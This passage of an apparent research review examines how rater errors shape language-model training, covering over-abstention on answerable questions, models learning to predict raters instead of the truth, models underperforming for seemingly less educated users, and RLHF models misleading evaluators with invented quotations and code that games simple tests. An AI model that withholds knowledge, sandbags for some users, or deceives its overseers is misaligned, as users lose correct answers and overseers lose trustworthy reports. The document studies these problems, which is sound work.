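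Some evidence suggests that instruction training leaves a model's factual knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the locations that mattered for judging simple factual statements were nearly identical (correlations of about 0.98 or higher), and the internal pattern that separates true from false statements changed little. The pattern behind refusals changed much more, but those were refusals of harmful requests, which may work differently from "I don't know".

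Rewarding a model for abstaining can widen the gap between what it knows and what it says. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model that lost half a point for abstaining answered every medical multiple-choice question and got 49.1% right. When it gained 0.3 points for abstaining, it abstained on every question. Some of the right answers must have been guesses, but probably not all. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a milder penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain more selectively. At a penalty of about 3, their model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. At about 9, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

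*DeclineCraft* (2026) provides the clearest before-and-after figures. It tests models that receive documents but may also use their own knowledge, including two trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer. The smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the original model had answered correctly before this training. The larger one abstained on 401, of which its original model had answered 52.4% correctly. The training worked as designed, but teaching the models to avoid answers the documents didn't support also led them to withhold many correct ones.

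Training a model to abstain can also improve the answers it still gives. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared TruthRL, a reward-based method, with a simple filter that removed the original model's uncertain answers. When both answered 72.7% of trivia questions, TruthRL made fewer errors because it had become better at answering.

### The missing comparison

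No published before-and-after comparison seems to isolate rater error as the cause of withheld knowledge. In the experiments on abstention, the reward or the training rule made the models abstain, which didn't require any mistake by a human rater.

The closest test of false alarms also comes from Yang and colleagues. Their AI grader agreed with people on 92% of 200 answers and never accepted one that people rejected, so its errors were all false alarms. Training with it still worked, but when they switched to a grader that accepted only exact matches, it rejected correct answers that were worded differently. This removed between 71% and 90% of the improvement, depending on the model. The experiment shows that false alarms can stop a model from learning to recall facts, but it doesn't show that they teach a model to abstain, because the models got no reward for abstaining.

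*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes close in another way, by replacing some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer, much as raters might credit the famous architect. But it measured reasoning accuracy, not whether models withheld facts.

A proper test would start with facts that a model reliably states. Researchers would train one copy on raters' marks and another on corrected marks for the same answers, allowing both to abstain. They would then run the five tests on questions that only the first copy had stopped answering. If the facts were invented, the researchers would know for certain where the model had learned them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) already does part of this by teaching models details about fictitious people, then training them to reply with one of 100 versions of "I don't know". In the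 proposed test, abstention would have to result from the raters' mistakes rather than from training designed to produce it.

### Whether "I don't know" is a lie

Suppose a model would name the local architect who designed a station in 95% of its attempts if it couldn't abstain, but when asked it replies "I don't know who designed the station." The case for calling this dishonest is that the reply makes a false claim about the model's own knowledge. If the model also has some internal indication that it could answer, the reply contradicts what it believes about itself.

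This argument assumes that a model can believe something it never states. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds in just one context. If encoding counted as belief, their definition would support the assumption, but it would also make every recall failure a lie. A person who can't remember a name isn't lying when they say they don't know it. Accusing a model of lying requires evidence that the fact was available when it replied, and neither recognition from a list nor a probe's ranking is enough to show that.

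The main reply is that "I don't know" often means "I'm not sure enough to say." A doctor who is 70% sure of a dose might reasonably say it. On this view, the model is truthfully declining to vouch for a claim, and it believes a claim only if it is confident enough to assert it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained models with different confidence thresholds in the prompts, so abstaining could mean that an answer fell short of the requested confidence. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't answer" as the same behavior.

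A model that abstains because its answer might be false can accurately say "I'm not sure enough". But if the model is certain and abstains because raters might reject a true answer, "I'm not sure enough" would be as false as "I don't know". The accurate explanation would be that a rater would probably mark the answer wrong.

Tests based on behavior can miss withheld knowledge. A model that has learned to withhold what it knows would also answer "I don't know" to the MASK benchmark's neutral questions, so the test would find no belief that contradicts those answers. Defining belief by the model's activations could reveal one, but the definition would have to specify how much internal evidence counts as belief.

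Developers can also decide in advance to count "I don't know" as an honest reply. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) does this for models trained to forget certain material, and its training method pushes the model's activations toward those associated with refusing. The reply is true if the method removes the knowledge, but if the method only blocks the answer, the reply is still false, even though the developer approved it.

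Declining to answer isn't dishonest in itself, but the wording can be misleading. "I can't confirm who designed it" could be true whether the model never learned the fact, can't recall it or is withholding it, while "I don't know" is misleading if the model is confident and could give the name. It would be a lie only if the model intended to mislead, which none of the five tests can detect. A model that has only learned which words avoid a penalty may have no such intention, but the user still doesn't get the architect's name.

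## Whether the model learns the truth or the raters' beliefs

A model that knows who designed the railway station can avoid a flag without saying "I don't know". It can name the famous architect who raters mistakenly believe designed it. The answer is confident and specific, so raters have no reason to suspect that the model has withheld anything.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, makes the best-known argument that training could produce a model that predicts what raters would say instead of answering with what it knows. Both kinds of model give the same answers when raters are right, so the labels can't distinguish them there, and training on the labels favors the model that predicts raters when they err.

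### The diamond in the vault

The example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the AI searches for plans they will approve. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake while the video still looks fine.

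A developer could add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer would train it on people's answers about simple plans and hope that it also answered honestly about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into ordinary language, so it reports the fake. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

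The argument assumes that the model has learned the truth. In the vault example, the predictor almost certainly represents the fake, because it could hardly predict otherwise that the camera will show a diamond after the swap. Nothing similar guarantees that a language model has learned who designed the station. If it hasn't, training on the famous name just teaches it a falsehood.

The model must also be able to predict what raters believe. This is easy to accept for a language model, since pretraining consists of predicting what people write. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper behind the misconceptions test, found that larger models were less truthful. The best model it tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. GPT-3 had learned to repeat popular errors even though no rater had rewarded it for doing so.

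The next claim, that correct labels can't separate the two reporters, is true by definition. But it doesn't show which one training will produce, and Christiano and colleagues say this isn't obvious. They want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail, even an unlikely one. Their argument therefore shows that a model could learn to predict raters, but not how often this happens.

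The claim about wrong labels matters most for false alarms, but in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues mostly leave it to an appendix. They expect careful developers to get the error rate very low, and they think the human simulator could win even with perfect labels. They say that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, the training could tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Single raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were wrong about a quarter of the time, which would mean about 2,500 errors in 10,000 examples.

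One of their proposals for reducing errors is to penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. This would discard labels from raters who have never heard of either architect, but a rater who is wrongly sure that the famous architect is the answer would still penalize the correct one.

Better-informed raters would help more. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these labels wrong. They object that a reporter could instead simulate the best-informed person, and would still fail on tricks that nobody understands. In the station example, simulating the best-informed person would be a good outcome, because a railway historian knows the answer. But this only works if the model can't distinguish the questions historians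 label from the others. Otherwise, it could give the historian's answer on those questions and the generalist's answer on the rest.

### What rater errors cost a truthful model

The advantage of predicting raters can be measured in bits. If a model gives a label a probability of p, its loss on that label is log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero if it was certain of the label and one if it gave the label a 50% chance. The sum over the data is the usual training loss in different units.

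Suppose raters mark 10,000 statements as true or false, and 5% of the marks are systematically wrong. A truthful model that allows for noise gives a 95% probability to the mark it knows to be correct. It pays

9,500 × log₂(1/0.95) + 500 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 703 + 2,161 = 2,864 bits

A perfect predictor of raters needs no bits to encode the labels, but it has to encode how raters err. If that takes fewer than about 2,860 extra bits, roughly 360 characters of plain text or a few sentences, the rater predictor is the shorter explanation of the data overall. "Raters credit old buildings to the best-known architect of the period" is well under that limit, and the model has already learned from pretraining who was well known.

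If the 500 mistakes had nothing in common, the predictor would have to list them. Listing which 500 of the 10,000 marks are wrong takes about 2,858 bits, almost exactly as many as the list would save.

A model also gains nothing by learning about the raters when their errors are random. Suppose each mark has a 5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the statement. On a new statement, a rater predictor can do no better than give the correct mark a 95% probability, as the truthful model does. Both have a total loss of about 2,860 bits.

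The amount at stake grows with the number of labels:

| Labels | 1% systematically wrong | 5% systematically wrong | 25% systematically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 810 bits | 2,860 bits | 8,110 bits |
| 100,000 | 8,080 bits | 28,640 bits | 81,130 bits |

A description of how raters err stays the same length however many labels they produce, so collecting more labels of the same kind increasingly favors a model that imitates the raters. Suppose describing what raters believe takes 1,000 more bits than describing the truth. With 10,000 labels, the truthful model gives the shorter description of the labels, including the exceptions, as long as fewer than about 1.3% of them (130 labels) are systematically wrong. With 100,000 labels, the limit falls to about 0.09% (about 90 labels).

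A truthful model can also use fewer bits by hedging. If it can recognize the 500 statements that raters misjudge, it can give "true" and "false" equal probabilities there, which takes one bit per statement. It then needs 500 bits instead of 2,864, plus the bits to encode which statements these are. Systematic rater errors can therefore lower a model's confidence in correct answers before they make it output anything false.

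Real training makes a limited number of changes to a pretrained model rather than comparing the lengths of descriptions, so the result depends heavily on which behavior is easier to reach from that model. In the vault example, the direct translator may be harder to reach, because the predictor may represent the world in terms very unlike ours, while the human simulator might reuse what the predictor already knows about people. A fact such as the architect's name needs little translation, since the model learned it from human writing. For ordinary facts like this, wrong labels are probably a bigger danger than the difficulty of translation.

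Attempts to make training favor the truthful reporter have run into problems. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano, found many flaws in one of his proposals and suggested fixes for some of them. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that a human simulator could add variety by picking at random among the situations a viewer would consider possible.

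### Strong models trained by weak ones

OpenAI researchers tested the question with models in the place of raters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. If the larger model only learned to imitate its supervisor, it should do no better than the small one. To find out how well it could have done, they trained another copy on correct labels. They then calculated

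gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

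The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to training on raters' judgments, so the good results on the other tasks are only modestly reassuring.

Burns and colleagues also measured the copying. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Actual agreement was often noticeably higher, so the students must have copied some of the errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 5 percentage points of the performance gap on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment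 requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, because a larger model should be better able to learn the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may have difficulty fitting other models' mistakes, at least with limited data. Students copied even fewer errors when the researchers added a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

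The models dated from 2023, and the researchers doubted that the result would carry over to human supervisors. A model that has read a great deal of human writing should predict people's errors much better than a small model's errors. During pretraining, the students had also seen people answer similar questions correctly, which may have made the right answers easier to bring out. This exposure is probably not the whole explanation, because students that had never trained on labeled images still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap in an experiment on recognizing objects in photographs.

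### Which errors a model copies

In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues varied how easy the errors were to predict. They extracted a language model's internal representations of science questions and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisors could use only some of the features in these representations, while the student could use all of them. It could therefore reproduce a supervisor's judgments exactly, mistakes included. With 13,000 labels, this is what happened:

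| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own, which the student can reproduce | Little better than the supervisor |
| Random, at the same overall rate | Much better than the labels |
| The supervisor's own plus random ones | About as good as that supervisor without the random errors |

The student filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as the calculation in bits would suggest. This result is the clearest demonstration here that a model can copy the errors a supervisor makes out of ignorance, though the supervisor was a classifier, not a person.

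In another test, the researchers changed correct labels on full language tasks according to different rules, keeping the error rate the same. The results varied widely by rule. When the errors fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, the student learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

Later theory explains part of this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that fit their labels with a linear method. In the simplest case, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth, they proved that

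student's error = truth it can't represent + supervisor's error that it can represent

The student improves on its supervisor only by failing to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but a student trained on one group ends up with an error of 3 and a student trained on the other ends up with 6. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the kinds of mistakes that are largest.

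This suggests that a large language model may learn its raters' false beliefs, because it can represent almost any belief that people write down. However, the theorem assumes a linear student that fits its labels as fully as it can, and developers usually stop training a language model long before that point.

Comparing raters with one another won't reliably reveal the problem either. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they all share. They construct two situations that have the same supervisor labels but different correct answers. A student trained on a particular supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without some correct labels, no method can reliably tell the two situations apart, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

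Other follow-ups find limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes brief training on weak labels and proves that, in its framework, the student doesn't in general converge on the truth, because the pretrained model and the labels are both biased and mixing them doesn't usually cancel the biases. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the student is later given questions unlike those it trained on.

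Whether a model learns the raters' mistakes depends less on their average accuracy than on how predictable those mistakes are. If most raters wrongly credit famous architects with obscure buildings, the model can easily learn to do the same. It is more likely to name the right architect if each rater names a different wrong person, because those errors give it little pattern to learn.

### Worse answers for less educated users

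A model that learned to give people the answers they already believe might give more false answers to less educated users. Perez and colleagues tested for this in a 2022 experiment on what they called sandbagging. They put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from the misconceptions test, and reported that models gave worse answers when the user seemed uneducated.

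Later evidence is mixed. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) describes a similar experiment with different models and a wider set of reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 1% with either kind of biography, with no significant difference between the two.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, did find a difference. They pointed out that Perez and colleagues had used only one test, had not studied publicly available models, and had not reported how the models performed without a user biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on the misconceptions test and on 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconceptions test when the user seemed less educated.

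However, some of those biographies differed in more than education. The less educated American "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked fixing old cars, while the educated one was a Harvard neuroscientist. The researchers therefore also wrote pairs of biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies, changing only the level of education. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
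|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

In this stricter comparison, education made no significant difference to GPT-4. Llama 3 did much worse on science when given any biography, and it did better for the less educated American users than for the more educated ones. Claude Opus was clearly worse for less educated users, especially the Iranian one. The effect therefore seems real for one 2024 model, but it isn't a general property of models trained on human feedback.

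Even Claude's result is weak evidence that it had learned its raters' misconceptions. In the main experiments, it refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, and the researchers did not count refusals as correct. Claude wrote to one user that a technical question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same kinds of question for other users, so it was withholding knowledge from particular people, often in a condescending way.

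The wrong answers could mean that a model was adapting to the user, as it does when it flatters someone by agreeing with them. The experiments with less closely matched biographies give slight evidence of this, because the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3 for less educated users fell significantly only on the questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses in truthfulness. But the researchers didn't ask what each user believed, so they couldn't check whether the wrong answers matched those beliefs.

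Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that less expert raters may have rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistakes. They didn't test this explanation, and it would explain only part of the pattern. A model that had learned only its raters' beliefs would give the same false answer to everyone, including the neuroscientist. To vary its answers by user, the model must also have learned to guess what a particular user believes or deserves to hear. It could have learned this from human prejudice in its pretraining data, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues also consider a likely cause.

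### Training that raises approval more than correctness

A model can also convince people with no prior opinion that a false answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning and compared how often people approved the models' answers with how often those answers were correct.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers used two reward models in turn, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to test a program. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing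 the two simplest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked code.

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded for arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
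| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column shows missed errors, with no separate figures for false alarms. After the first kind of training, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before.

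After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and invented quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators wrote, even when it failed many other tests.

None of these results show a model adopting its evaluators' false beliefs. The evaluators had just been given the passage and had no prior belief about the answer for the model to repeat. The model persuaded them that a wrong answer was right. The programming model came closer to exploiting a gap in its evaluators' knowledge, but it learned what they would fail to check rather than a false belief they held.

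Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

There is good reason to be cautious about these numbers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review of the code published by ICLR Blogposts, reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. It also reports that one of the experiments, with the problems fixed, gave no evidence for the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

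The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute whether these experiments show ordinary training producing that behavior. Until someone repeats all three experiments with the bugs fixed, the rise in errors that people approved is better evidence of what a badly flawed reward can do than of what happens in a typical chatbot.

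## Training methods that rely less on what raters know

Developers can get better ratings from the raters they already have by showing them evidence, sending them only the cases an AI is unsure about, and giving skilled raters more weight. Developers can also rely less on raters by letting them decline to judge, using an AI grader instead, or training the model without human labels. Each of these methods still needs some source of truth, and that source has its own gaps.

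### Letting raters answer "cannot tell"

The easiest change is to add a "cannot tell" option to the rating form. When a rater who doesn't know the subject ticks it, the developer leaves the answer out of the reward instead of counting it as false. Google's contractors had a similar option until 2024, when new guidelines told them not to skip specialist prompts.

Suppose a model is certain who designed each of many obscure stations, and raters can confirm 30% of its answers but can't settle the rest. A confirmed answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If unconfirmed answers count as false and score −1, a true answer averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model does better by saying "I don't know". If unconfirmed answers score 0, a true answer averages 0.3 points, so the model should give it.

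The effect on a less certain model depends on which answers raters can settle. Let c be the share of true answers they confirm and r the share of false answers they refute, and suppose they never confirm a false answer or refute a true one. With a penalty of L, answering beats abstaining when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > L·r / (c + L·r)

| True answers confirmed (c) | False answers refuted (r) | Threshold if L = 1 | Threshold if L = 3 |
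|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| 30% | 5% | 14% | 33% |

If raters can confirm true answers as often as they can refute false ones, the threshold stays where the developer set it, even if they can rarely do either. The last row is the dangerous case because raters may seldom be able to refute an invented name, and the model then loses little by guessing. For example, no website states that an imaginary architect did not design a station.

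Leaving cases out also changes which subjects the model trains on. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The first was about the engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones, which grew more obscure along the way. An AI grader compared claims from a sample of articles with Wikipedia and marked each one supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that every article makes about the same number of claims:

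| Links from the start | Subjects on Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Impossible to settle | Share of all claims the grader could judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | About 79% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | About 50% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | About 29% |

If a developer trained only on the claims that raters had judged, an article six links out would provide little more than a third as much feedback as an article two links out. The model's behavior on obscure subjects would then depend mostly on what it had learned from familiar ones.

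The judged claims are also a flattering sample. Nearly all of them were true at every distance, so training on them would reward confident detail almost every time. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, only more claims that the evidence can't settle. They may be right, but an invented detail about a minor figure would usually be impossible to settle too, so the results can't separate knowledge from invention. A developer could find out by thoroughly researching a random sample of the unsettled claims, in archives if necessary. If 70% turned out to be true, an unsettled claim would be worth 0.4 points on average, with 1 point for a true claim and a penalty of 1 for a false one.

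Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, propose a softer version for automatic verifiers, which shrinks a doubtful verdict instead of discarding it. The verifier scores a claim from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported) using a set of source texts. The procedure then removes the sentences most similar to the claim and scores it again. If Δ is the size of the change, the verdict's weight is

w = σ( (Δ − μ) / τ )

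where μ is the median change in a calibration sample and τ sets how sharply the weight rises. A verdict that barely moves when the most relevant evidence disappears probably never rested on that evidence. In a pilot on 100 questions, three verifiers were all more accurate on the claims where the score moved more.

Suppose the local architect's name scores −0.6 because the sources don't mention him, and −0.5 after the removal. With μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the weight is about 0.05, and the factual penalty shrinks from 0.6 to 0.03. But if a sentence in one of the sources wrongly credits the famous architect, removing it changes the score a lot and the penalty stays large. A "cannot tell" box also doesn't help when a human rater is sure of the wrong architect.

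### AI graders that search the web

An AI grader draws on far more text than any rater has read, and it can look up information it lacks. The grader in *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about audio, writes its own search queries, assesses the results and searches again if it needs more evidence. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search raised models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. AI graders also flag problems that people miss. In the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, GPT-5 alone flagged 389 of the 834 passages that went to review, and the reviewers found an error in most of the 834.

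Finding the right page doesn't help if the grader doesn't open it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, models given identical search results answered without opening a page in anywhere from 2.6% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Answers based only on search previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, versus 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Harder cases may not have been spread evenly between the two groups, but a grader that relies on previews could easily mark an up-to-date answer wrong.

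Some facts aren't on any page that a grader can open. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 vetted websites for 433 subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, and found nothing usable for 28% of them. A wider search would find more, but it would also return more unreliable pages. If the only record of the station's architect was a parish newsletter that has gone offline, a grader that has to choose between true and false will probably flag his name, just as a rater would after an unsuccessful search.

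AI graders also flag claims that the source in front of them supports. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen2.5-32B to mark unsupported passages in other models' answers, which gave them labels for training a hallucination monitor. They audited 90 answers containing 220 flagged passages and found that most of the flags were right. The main error was over-flagging, and clear misses were rare. Qwen flagged the statement that a restaurant was in Santa Barbara, although the source record gave that city, and flagged "cooking spray" in a recipe that called for it.

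This judge had no web search, and its task was to check whether the source passage supported an answer, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues counted it as correct when it flagged a true explanation of DNA replication that the passage didn't contain. If flags on true statements count as false alarms, the judge raised even more of them than the audit found. The audit doesn't include the number of wrong flags among the 220. The false alarms were concentrated in long, list-like answers and were much less common in summaries.

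Saeed and Razniewski's check of their own grader supports the same conclusion. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged only 24 of the claims to be refuted, so at least nine of the grader's 33 refutations were wrong by that person's judgment.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, provide full counts. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, repeatedly, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from four European guidelines. The researchers went through all 606 flags:

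| What the grader had flagged | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| A claim that agreed with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| A claim that followed a different edition of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

The two middle rows are false alarms, which make up 47% of the total. The grader accepted 14,274 claims, and a physician's blind review of 100 of these suggested that about 3.2% were wrong. At that rate, about 95% of all the claims were true, and the grader flagged only about 2% of the true ones. This still produced about as many false alarms as correct flags because true claims were so common.

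GPT-5.4 then rewrote whatever the grader had flagged. Of 75 distinct claims that the grader had wrongly judged false, the rewriting made 15 false. No training took place, so these errors resulted directly from the grader's false alarms.

A stronger grader helps, but it still makes many of the same mistakes. Masimov and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages, and it repeated 48% of the weaker grader's 235 clear mistakes. It also failed to confirm 18% of the real errors. In other studies, graders disagree so widely that the result depends largely on which one is used. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five AI judges assessed answers from two small models acting as a dental hygiene coach. Flag rates ranged from 3.5%, for a judge assessing a model from its own family, to 39%, for GPT-6.1 Sol assessing the other model. For 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, at least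 one other judge agreed. The rest could be false alarms or errors that only GPT-6.1 Sol was good enough to catch, and it would take an expert to tell which. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, one automatic verifier called 28.8% of claims unsupported and another 11.0%.

A single AI grader also has the same blind spots on every answer, so a model can learn its mistakes more easily than those of many different people. AI graders are probably still the better choice for most factual questions, because they correct so many errors that come from ignorance. Developers who use one need people to check a sample of its flags specifically, because its overall accuracy can look excellent even when half of its flags are wrong.

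### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

When a penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to abstain, the habit can spread to questions it could answer, as Che and colleagues found. Their repair removes abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It then earns

reward = α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is marked right and 0 if it is marked wrong. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and shows users only the answers whose reported confidence is above it.

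The squared term is a proper score, meaning that the model gets the best average result by reporting the true probability. If the answer has a probability q of being marked right, the average squared error is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when c = q. Neither boasting nor false modesty pays.

The first term is needed because a proper score alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. With α = 0, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average, but it would earn 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 removes this incentive. At α = 2, which they used, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

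They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B this way on the same mixture of easy and hard trivia on which it had stopped answering under the penalty. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and coverage, the share of questions with a reported confidence above the threshold, rose from 47% to around 80%. In a single run with the 7B model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple trained layer, so they haven't shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

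The repair fixes the way a model learns from its marks. It can't fix the marks. Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer, and raters flag 40% of true answers and pass 10% of false ones. The probability that the answer passes is

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575

so the model learns to report 57.5%. This is a perfectly accurate estimate of the chance of approval, which is all that the labels can teach. With these raters, the report is always 0.1 + 0.5p, where p is the model's real chance of being right. It can't go above 60%, even for a model that knows the answer for certain. A developer who set the threshold at 75% to keep medical answers safe would never show users an answer.

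Anyone who knew the raters' error rates could undo this. With f and m again standing for the rates of false alarms and missed errors, the correction is

p = (c − m) / (1 − f − m)

which turns 57.5% back into 95%. But the error rates have to be right for the subject in question. Take the earlier example in which raters flag 5% of true answers on familiar topics, 65% on obscure ones and 11% on average, and pass 10% of false answers throughout. A model that is certain about an obscure fact would report 35%. Correcting this with the average rates gives only 32%, which is no help at all. To find the right rates for obscure topics, the developer needs gold labels on obscure topics, the very thing that was missing.

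The reward for right answers has the same flaw. Suppose raters pass the famous architect's name 80% of the time and the local man's 30%. At α = 2, a model that accurately reports these rates as its confidence earns an average of 2.44 points for naming the architect and 1.39 for naming the local man, so it learns to give the architect's name, which is wrong, with high confidence. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can mark, where this shouldn't come up often.

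Even with poor raters, the method has an advantage over rewarding abstention. The model keeps answering, so its knowledge stays visible to the developer. If better labels arrive later, the developer can recalculate the confidence or lower the threshold without having to train the model to stop abstaining.

### Labels that the model makes itself

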